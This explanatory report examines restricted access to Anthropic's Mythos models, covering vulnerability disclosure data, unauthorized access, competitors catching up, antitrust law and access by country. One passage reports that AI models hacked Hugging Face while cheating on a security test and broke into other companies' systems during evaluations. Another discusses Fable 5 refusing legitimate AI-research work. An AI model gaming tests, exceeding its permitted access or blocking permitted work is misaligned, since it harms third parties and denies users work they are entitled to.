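External flaw reports to Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024.

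### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

Publishing a flaw helps customers protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look, so the more than twofold increase in disclosures might have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

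But the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the vulnerabilities published each month for the 13 firms within three months of their publication.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose the firms publish 400 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 6 of them, or 1.5%. Later the firms publish 900 flaws in a month, and attackers again exploit 6. The share has fallen to 0.7%, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before, an effect Mosk calls dilution.

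The lower share is reassuring about disclosure, because it suggests that attackers made little use of the extra flaws in the first few months. But it is not evidence that customers suffered fewer attacks, because the data show no fall in the number, only in the share.

The same applies to zero-days, which in Mosk's study are flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public. If defenders were getting to flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days should have fallen, and it did not. Only their share of published flaws fell, by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone has attacked their customers, whereas a model that scans code mostly finds flaws nobody is using, so adding thousands of scanned flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

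Mosk's abstract concludes that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is literally true of flaws that nobody had exploited, but readers could easily take it to mean that the fixes pre-empted attacks. Mosk is more careful in the body of the paper, writing that the evidence does not show pre-emption and treating the fall in the share of flaws exploited as suggestive.

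Restricted access could still have had a benefit that these numbers don't show. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and the Glasswing firms have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to see so soon. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

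Attacks did not grow, even though a widely used forecasting system rated the extra flaws as just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones and, compared with the 26 large firms, public exploit code for Glasswing flaws grew about as fast as disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding targets. If so, the result may not last, because a cheap model that writes working exploits would increase that capacity.

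### What the study cannot settle

Anthropic chose the 13 firms because many people depend on their software, and most of the firms have large security teams. A small company with two engineers might use the model to find just as many flaws but repair far fewer.

Anthropic also gave the Glasswing firms usage credits, and managers who had just heard about a dangerous new AI had good reason to assign more staff to security. The study cannot fully separate these influences from the effect of the model itself. Chinese firms had no access to any Anthropic model and relied on weaker domestic ones. Mosk checked whether the February release of Claude Opus 4.6 could explain the results and found that the Mythos effect remained. But from July, Glasswing firms could also buy Fable 5 like any other customer, so the results for later months probably reflect more than restricted access.

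Chinese disclosure rules are unlikely to explain the sudden change in April 2026. Since 2021, vendors have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers have been barred from publishing details before a fix exists. Rules that old could explain a constant gap between the groups, but not a sudden change. A secret tightening of the rules could have caused one, but Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, up from 46 to 62 a month.

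The comparison with Chinese firms is much weaker for attacks. When a flaw in a Chinese product is exploited, the first public evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published. For Glasswing firms, it usually appears on the day of publication or earlier. Only eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products in the main study period had a recorded attack within three months. The 26 large firms are a better comparison for attacks. The fall in the exploited share relative to those firms was clear over three months but not over one, while the fall relative to the Chinese firms was clear over one month but not over three.

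Mosk could see when a company released a patch but not whether anyone installed it. A patch doesn't protect an office that never installs it, and attackers may learn what to try by studying it.

### Ten thousand serious flaws, and how many were fixed

The disclosed flaws are only part of what the partners found. On May 22, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 firms. The figures measure different things, but the large gap suggests that most of the discoveries were still secret. They may have been waiting for repairs, and Mosk's measures of repair speed would miss them because those measures mainly cover public flaws.

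Anthropic has not said how many of the 10,000 its partners fixed, but it has published figures for a separate project in which its own staff used Claude models to search open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the early counts of reports and patches, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
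|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the findings appear to be real. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94%. But checking takes time, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write and test a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

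The low number of patches has other causes. Maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and in May most reports were still recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. These explanations were weaker by November, when about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch.

Whether flaws get patched may depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds them. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were repairing their own software and did not have to persuade a volunteer to do it.

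Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June that he found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and he objected to the company's refusal to release details. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in the public ledger, as reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard.

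Garrity also compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This is a good reason to discount headline counts based on a model's own ratings. VulnCheck sells competing information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison using the ledger.

Anthropic later lowered some totals itself. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings.

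Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had found those flaws in the meantime. An attacker could also find a flaw while the report waits in a queue.

### How much of this required Mythos?

If older public models could have found the same flaws, the credit belongs partly to the money and attention that came with Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, examined this in June and distinguished between discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit for a known one.

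Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploit development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put it about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Reports that the two models were about equal often cited tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview that the partners never used.

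Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in discovering vulnerabilities was. It had no suitable benchmark, and heavy spending could have caused much of the sharp rise in serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations in April and May. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

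The software tool curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on its heavily checked code. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which only one was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. By contrast, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The two results are compatible if Mythos Preview finds many vulnerabilities only in code that nobody has already searched thoroughly with AI.

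Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter. Garrity's comparison suggests that it is still unreliable at identifying which ones matter. But fewer false alarms would be valuable in practice, since the speed of software repair depends on how much time people have to do it.

The same 21 organizations published about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities in June and 2,500 in July, according to Epoch AI (2026). Their monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. By the summer, several companies sold capable models, OpenAI had its own program for defenders, and interest in bug hunting had grown, so Glasswing was responsible for only part of the increase.

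### Unauthorized access from the first day

Restricted access can keep a capability from attackers only if unauthorized users can't get in. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it.

A group of unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without a sophisticated attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained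 access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems.

The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and nothing suggests that it copied the weights, so Anthropic could still revoke the group's access. But the group reportedly still had access two weeks after the announcement. Someone with worse intentions could have produced many exploits in that time.

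David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that if a random online forum had got in, China must have too. His claim about China is a guess, but a reasonable one for defenders to plan around.

One incident isn't enough to estimate how often leaks happen, but it shows that counting approved organizations understates the risk. The people who got in came through a contractor, not a partner Anthropic had approved.

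Restricting customers' access also doesn't limit what a developer's own models do during testing. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. According to Epoch AI, the two models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken into other companies' systems during evaluations.

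### How soon others caught up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving fast, and competitors appeared within weeks.

| Model | Available (2026) | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 7, to selected partners | 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 23, with safeguards | 40.7 on the same test |
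| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | June 16 | 21.4 on the same test |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | October, with weights in November | Similar to Mythos 5 on three simulated attacks |

Open-weight models matter most, because one that matches Mythos ends the defenders' head start. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models in July performed like closed models that were four to seven months older, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute described this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

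Its July tests did not show whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview's leap. At first it seemed they would not. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found in the summer that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

Its successor closed much of that gap. On December 8, AISI announced in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos 5 for the first time. The institute used new simulated networks with stronger defenses than its earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest of them. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

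Mythos 5 is slightly more capable than Mythos Preview. Defenders with access to the original model therefore had about seven months before anyone could download something comparable. This happened a little sooner than Anthropic had forecast in June, when it expected it to take another 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so its approved users still have an advantage, but attackers can now get the capabilities of Mythos 5 without access to it.

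### What the PHP flaws show

Some people called October 2026 "Black October" after a series of serious disclosures. One was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialize.

The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. These models could therefore help people find critical flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. Restricting access to Mythos did not limit that ability to Anthropic's partners.

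Defenders found these flaws and reported them. But word leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they could be fixed. Five days after PHP released the patches, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

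The episode supports both sides. It shows that defenders outside a small approved group can find flaws that matter to everyone, which favors wider access, but also that defenders have little time once a flaw becomes known, which is why Anthropic wanted them to start early. It does not show whether criminals with the same models would have found the flaws first.

### The benefit of giving access and the benefit of denying it

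Mosk's study mostly measures the benefit of giving defenders access. It compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, during months when attackers supposedly lacked it. The Glasswing firms found and disclosed far more flaws, which would be a benefit even if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone on the same day. The study includes no comparison in which attackers also had the model, so it cannot show what the restriction prevented.

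The best argument for denying access is indirect and comes from Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and developing exploits. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in exploit development, which attackers need more than defenders do. Public models were already good at finding flaws, so denying people that ability probably protected less. Anthropic's current rules draw a similar line. They let anyone use Fable models to look for vulnerabilities but still block requests to write exploits.

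GPT-5.5 went on sale in April and no catastrophe followed, as skeptics point out. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview would have been equally harmless, because GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits and came with safeguards.

Restricting access also helps defenders only as much as they can improve security in the time it gives them. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 4,458 open-source flaws for which it knew of no patch. Known patches had risen by about 100 a month since May. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, but an open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5 came out in November. Some of those flaws will turn out to be harmless, and patching may speed up, but having more people to write and install fixes would probably have helped more than a few extra months of restriction.

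Kimi K3.1 Pro now allows a rough test of both benefits. If attackers exploit many more flaws now that anyone can download such a model, the restriction on Mythos was probably preventing some attacks. If the increase is smaller for the 13 Glasswing firms' products than for those of similar companies, early access probably made their products safer. Other models are also improving, which will make the comparison less clear. The first three months of data on flaws published in November will not be complete until the end of February 2027.

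## How does control over access affect competition?

A developer that controls access can help some companies get ahead of their rivals. If it sells products in the same market, it can also give itself an advantage. A restriction can serve both safety and profit, so outsiders often can't tell which reason was decisive.

Control over access affects competition most clearly in the security industry. For decades, security companies competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In June 2026, Axios described access to AI models as a new source of advantage.

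### Early access in the security industry

A security vendor with access to a better model can find flaws that its competitors miss, publish research that attracts customers, and build features that others cannot yet copy. Part of this lead can outlast the restriction, because early users already have months of practice with the model and software built around it by the time it opens to everyone.

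According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Mythos Preview turned flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Any company that sells simulated break-ins would want that ability before its competitors had it. The launch partners Anthropic named for Project Glasswing included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. Axios reported that other organizations spent the next two months lobbying for access.

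When partners are chosen by how much harm an attack on their code could cause, vendors that are already large have an advantage because more people use their software. A startup with a better product but few customers would do badly by this standard.

Membership in Glasswing may be valuable apart from the model. Akamai, a security and web-delivery company, included the benefits of joining in its forward-looking statements, while warning that the model might not perform as expected at scale. Forrester's *Project Glasswing: The 10 Consequences Nobody's Writing About Yet* predicts that insurers will at first check their customers' security through companies that have Mythos. If so, an excluded vendor could lose contracts despite having equally good tools.

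It is unclear how much business has moved. Mosk's study found that outside researchers shifted toward other companies' code, but it measured flaws, not sales.

### When the supplier also competes

Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, and switched its scans to Mythos 5 on August 21, 2026. At that point, Mythos 5 was only "coming soon" to partners' tools, and many of those partners had already built security products on the older Opus models. A business choosing a scanner that week could therefore get Mythos 5 from Anthropic but not from a partner whose product still ran on Opus.

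Anthropic also charged only its standard token prices for the scans. A partner that buys tokens from Anthropic has other costs to cover, so it may struggle to match that price.

The delay could have an innocent explanation. Anthropic controls every part of its own scanner, while each partner's product needs separate checks to make sure users can't steer the model toward attacks. Those checks could account for a delay of a few weeks, but a year would be much harder to explain.

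Similar disputes have arisen outside security. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* relays a report that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then expanded the product until it competed with theirs. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". The coding tool Cursor depends on Claude models and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex also competes with some of OpenAI's customers.

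Using a weaker model would make these customers' products worse, but buying the best one funds a competitor that also sets the price of their most important input. Some of the loudest critics have a stake in the dispute. The investor Martin Casado, who predicted in April that only model creators would eventually have the most powerful models, sits on Cursor's board.

### Windsurf loses most of its access

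In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf said that it had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025).

The cut covered nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf found some capacity through other providers and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Its free users now needed their own API keys to use these Claude models. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had also not received direct access to Claude 4 at launch.

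The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the reported takeover was the main reason for the cut. Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing capacity.

The decision was openly commercial. A safety reason would have been implausible, because Windsurf's users could still reach the same models with their own keys. The sale to OpenAI never happened. Windsurf's executives went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, which made another coding tool. By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Kaplan's explanation, although new computing capacity may also have helped restore access.

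Companies commonly refuse to supply a direct competitor, but the short notice is harder to defend. Windsurf's users had no part in the takeover talks, yet they had to change how they worked within days.

### OpenAI loses its access

Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's API access became public on August 1, 2025, a few days before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic apparently gave no advance notice. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, Anthropic told OpenAI it had cut off access because OpenAI had breached its terms. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the GPT-5 launch.

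The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and how the models handled self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

According to Crouse (2025) in *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI replied that this was industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. OpenAI said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

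Both companies could be right about what happened, because the same test can serve both safety and competition. If OpenAI finds that Claude handles questions about self-harm better than its own model does, it can use the result to make that model safer and more competitive. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. A limited account for agreed safety tests would have separated the two purposes better than a full cut-off.

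### Bans on rival models and limits on distillation

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its service to build a competing product. One purpose of such a ban is to prevent distillation, which here means training a rival model on large numbers of Claude's answers. In *Anthropic Cuts Off OpenAI's Access to Claude Over Terms Violation*, minimaxir links to a report that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude without permission.

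The commercial case for limiting distillation is that training a leading model is expensive, and a rival that can copy much of the result cheaply has less reason to pay for its own research. The safety case is that the copy may have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards.

To limit distillation, a developer can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic requests, cap their use, or hide the model's detailed reasoning. These measures can also hinder honest researchers, because running a large benchmark may look much like distillation.

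The safety case for restricting access is strongest for dangerous capabilities and does not support a ban on every competing product. A startup building a better writing assistant poses little danger, and a rival laboratory might have stricter safeguards than Anthropic. Applied to these companies, the ban mainly protects Anthropic's business.

Fable 5's limits on AI research, such as building systems to train large models or designing AI chips, raised the same problem in June 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, Anthropic said its methods included rewriting prompts and adjusting the model's internal processing. Anthropic said the limits avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

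Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Making the limits visible addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, thought it would be better to drop these refusals entirely.

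Some other laboratories may be as careful as Anthropic, so if Anthropic replies that it can vouch only for its own precautions, that would be a reason to vet theirs.

### When American law requires a company to supply

American companies may generally choose their customers. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called Trinko. Verizon had failed to fill orders from rival telephone companies that a 1996 law required it to serve. A law firm that was a customer of one of those rivals sued Verizon under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and lost.

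The Court reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, make judges set prices and terms, and encourage collusion. Having a monopoly is also lawful in itself, so a plaintiff has to show anticompetitive conduct as well as monopoly power.

There are narrow exceptions. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth, and refused to sell that rival its tickets even at full retail price. This suggested it was giving up short-term profit to weaken a competitor. In *Otter Tail* (1973), an electricity company transmitted power for some customers but refused to do so for others.

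Windsurf was more like the smaller ski company than a new applicant would be, because it had been buying Claude access and was willing to keep paying. But Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so it could probably sell that capacity to someone else without losing money. Windsurf could also get Claude models from other providers or use alternatives such as Gemini.

Lawyers disagree about how much Trinko protects companies that refuse to deal. The legal scholar Erik Hovenkamp calls the common standard for refusal claims "virtually impossible to satisfy", but Kades argued in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks* that companies exaggerate the ruling's reach. Koenig (2025) reported in *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* that Apple, Google and others had failed to recast claims about locking in customers as refusal-to-deal cases.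 A developer that supplied a model only to customers who promised not to buy from its rivals would therefore have less protection than one that declined to sell.

### The European tests

European law puts more duties on a dominant company. The older test for when refusing access is unlawful comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper's home-delivery network. McDermott's *Game-Changing Ruling in Google Antitrust Battle* explains that access must be indispensable to the applicant's business and that refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition in the market concerned. The refusal must also lack an objective justification.

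The 2025 Android Auto judgment made some claims easier. The energy company Enel had asked Google to make Enel's app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a dominant company's refusal to give access to its platform can be abusive even if access is not indispensable, provided that the company built the platform for others to use and access makes their products more attractive. The refusal can be abusive even if the excluded company keeps growing. In this case, Google could justify its refusal if no suitable template existed and creating one was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security. Otherwise, it had to develop a template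 within a reasonable time, possibly for a fee.

According to Paul, Weiss' *ECJ Hands Down Landmark Decision on Access Restriction Abuses*, the *Bronner* test now applies only to infrastructure that a dominant company owns and built solely for its own business. Noerr's *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities* adds that when third parties already have access, this is a sign that the newer test applies.

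### Could a refused security firm win?

Suppose a small company wants to build Mythos 5 into its scanner. It offers to pay the normal price and meet the same security conditions as Anthropic's partners, but is refused.

In the United States, the best argument for the company denied access would be that Anthropic already sells the same model to its competitors, as in *Otter Tail*. But the company has no earlier dealings with Anthropic to cite, and Anthropic's safety reason makes it hard to prove that Anthropic aimed to weaken a rival.

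Its chances would be better in Europe. Anthropic already lets outside organizations use Mythos 5, which suggests that the Android Auto test would apply. Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply for Anthropic's three access tiers, but a company that wants to build Mythos 5 into a product can only register its interest. Such a company could argue that Anthropic should create a workable route to access within a reasonable time, just as Google had to develop a template.

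Anthropic would argue that safety justifies the refusal. The Android Auto judgment concerned the security of the platform itself, while Anthropic mainly fears that users will attack other people's systems. A court would probably consider that danger too, but it might ask why Anthropic considered a partner's scanner safe enough but not this one.

The firm's case is weakest on market power, which it has to show under both systems. OpenAI sells comparable services, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests. cep's *Competition in GenAI* found that the market for foundation models, the general models on which other products run, had become notably more competitive than cep had expected. The firm could reply that its customers won't accept a Chinese model such as Kimi and that OpenAI has also refused it access. It would still have to show that Anthropic was dominant, because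 a lack of good alternatives for one firm isn't enough to prove market power.

### Complaints and inquiries in 2026

The most prominent antitrust actions of 2026 concern conduct other than control over access. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would reduce the value of what the subscribers had paid for. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the suit relies on the companies' responses to an essay by Amodei. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint consists largely of the companies' own public statements.

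The suit matters for access because American courts are more suspicious of joint action than of one company's refusal. In Trinko, the Court noted that joint exclusion is also simpler to remedy, since a judge can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms. If Anthropic let CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks vote on whether a competitor could join Glasswing, the excluded company would have a much stronger case. Developers who shared a list of banned users could raise similar questions, even if the aim was to stop criminals.

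AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. MLex's *AI industry book destruction merits US FTC antitrust probe* (2026) reports that in August, civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI companies' destructive scanning of books, which the groups said could deprive startups of training material.

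The closest case about access involves WhatsApp, whose owner, Meta, announced a ban in October 2025 on rival AI assistants on its interface for businesses. This left Meta's own assistant as the only one on WhatsApp. Meta readmitted rivals in March 2026 for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee, on a first assessment, as equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. On June 9, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access while the investigation continued.

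Such speed matters in AI markets. Legion Legaltech, which sued the US government over the Fable 5 suspension, argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained", according to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

### Does restriction pay?

Developers can reasonably reply that restricting a model loses them sales, and that anyone they refuse can soon get the same capability from a rival. Sharecast News (2026) reported that by May 2026, about a month after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI was offering the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic were at an earlier stage.

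But refusing access can be profitable if the developer has a competing product. In a hypothetical case, selling access to a security vendor would earn the developer $1 million in profit. Without access, the vendor would lose $5 million in sales, and the developer's own scanner would win some of them at a 60% profit margin.

| Share of the lost sales that the developer wins | Extra profit | Net result of refusing |
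|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.6 million | Loss of $0.4 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million | Gain of $0.5 million |

The developer must win a third of the lost sales to break even. In August 2026, Claude Security was still a public beta for Enterprise customers, so Anthropic would probably have won only a small share. That made the reply fairly convincing, but it will become less so if the scanner grows into a major product.

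Selective access also earns money directly. Axios noted that it lets both companies sell powerful models while keeping them from attackers, at a time when both were considering going public.

### Signs of a commercial motive

The most useful sign of whether safety explains a restriction is how the developer treats its own products. If its scanner gets a new model months before equally secure partner products do, or faces looser limits, safety is a poor explanation. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, describes a draft EU rule that would require Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android on terms equivalent to those for its own services. Regulators could similarly compare the terms on which a developer's own products and other companies' products get a restricted model, including price and release date.

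The comparison should include research inside the company. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones is some evidence that it accepts limits on its own work, but two weeks is short compared with a restriction that has no end date.

A safety restriction should also match the danger. It should loosen when the capability becomes widely available, and it should be no stricter for a harmless competitor than for any other harmless customer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a test case. If Anthropic keeps denying vendors Mythos 5's abilities long after anyone can download something similar, it will need a better reason than its original one.

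Another warning sign is a developer changing its explanation for refusing access. In the Android Auto case, Google first said that only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later cited security and limited resources. New evidence can justify a new reason, but a developer is easier to believe if it writes down its reasons before refusing anyone.

How a developer handles applicants' information also affects competition. To get access, a security company may have to describe its methods, customers and unmet needs, all of which would help the team that builds Claude Security. A developer concerned only with safety has no reason to let that team see the applications.

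## Who is left out, by country, size and means?

Restricted access also leaves out people who don't compete with anyone in the AI industry. A bank may be based in a country where access isn't offered, and a small hospital may have no staff who can run the model. A chemist may win free access but then have to wait for a university office to approve its use.

### The first partners were American

All eleven outside partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing in April 2026 are based in the United States. By June 1, some UK financial institutions also had access, but most other users were still vetted US companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. A day later, Anthropic expanded access to organizations in more than 15 countries and said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further.

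Limiting access to American companies is easier to defend for software makers than for banks, because software makers' updates reach customers everywhere. When JPMorganChase repairs its systems, it mainly protects its own customers, and a bank in Tokyo still has to search its own code for flaws.

Japan's three largest banks got help from the US government. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that their officials met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on May 12, and that the US side signaled it would consider their request for access favorably. A day later, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who expected the banks to have access by the end of May. Several US banks already had access to the model.

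In India, the National Payments Corporation and a few banks sought early access, according to The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people use the corporation's payment systems, so, like most of the June partners, it would probably have met the standard that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reports that the Indian government negotiated with both Washington and Anthropic and asked for equitable access. But Indian officials also saw the model as a threat, and the headline of Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* suggests that the government itself kept some banks from using it.

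### The European Union's five-month wait

Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Mythos in the spring. The model had found flaws in software that European banks use, and no EU institution could see the findings. Around the end of May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the US export order of June 12 came before they agreed on terms. On July 1, the European Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

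ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

Some organizations that had joined early kept Mythos Preview in June while the newer models were offline. Constantin (2026) names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Joining early therefore gave them a model to fall back on as well as a head start.

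Anthropic was only partly responsible for the EU's delay. A person familiar with the talks expected any EU access to need the US government's approval, according to Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos. The EU also had work to do, since Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the talks had moved on to arranging secure access on the European side.

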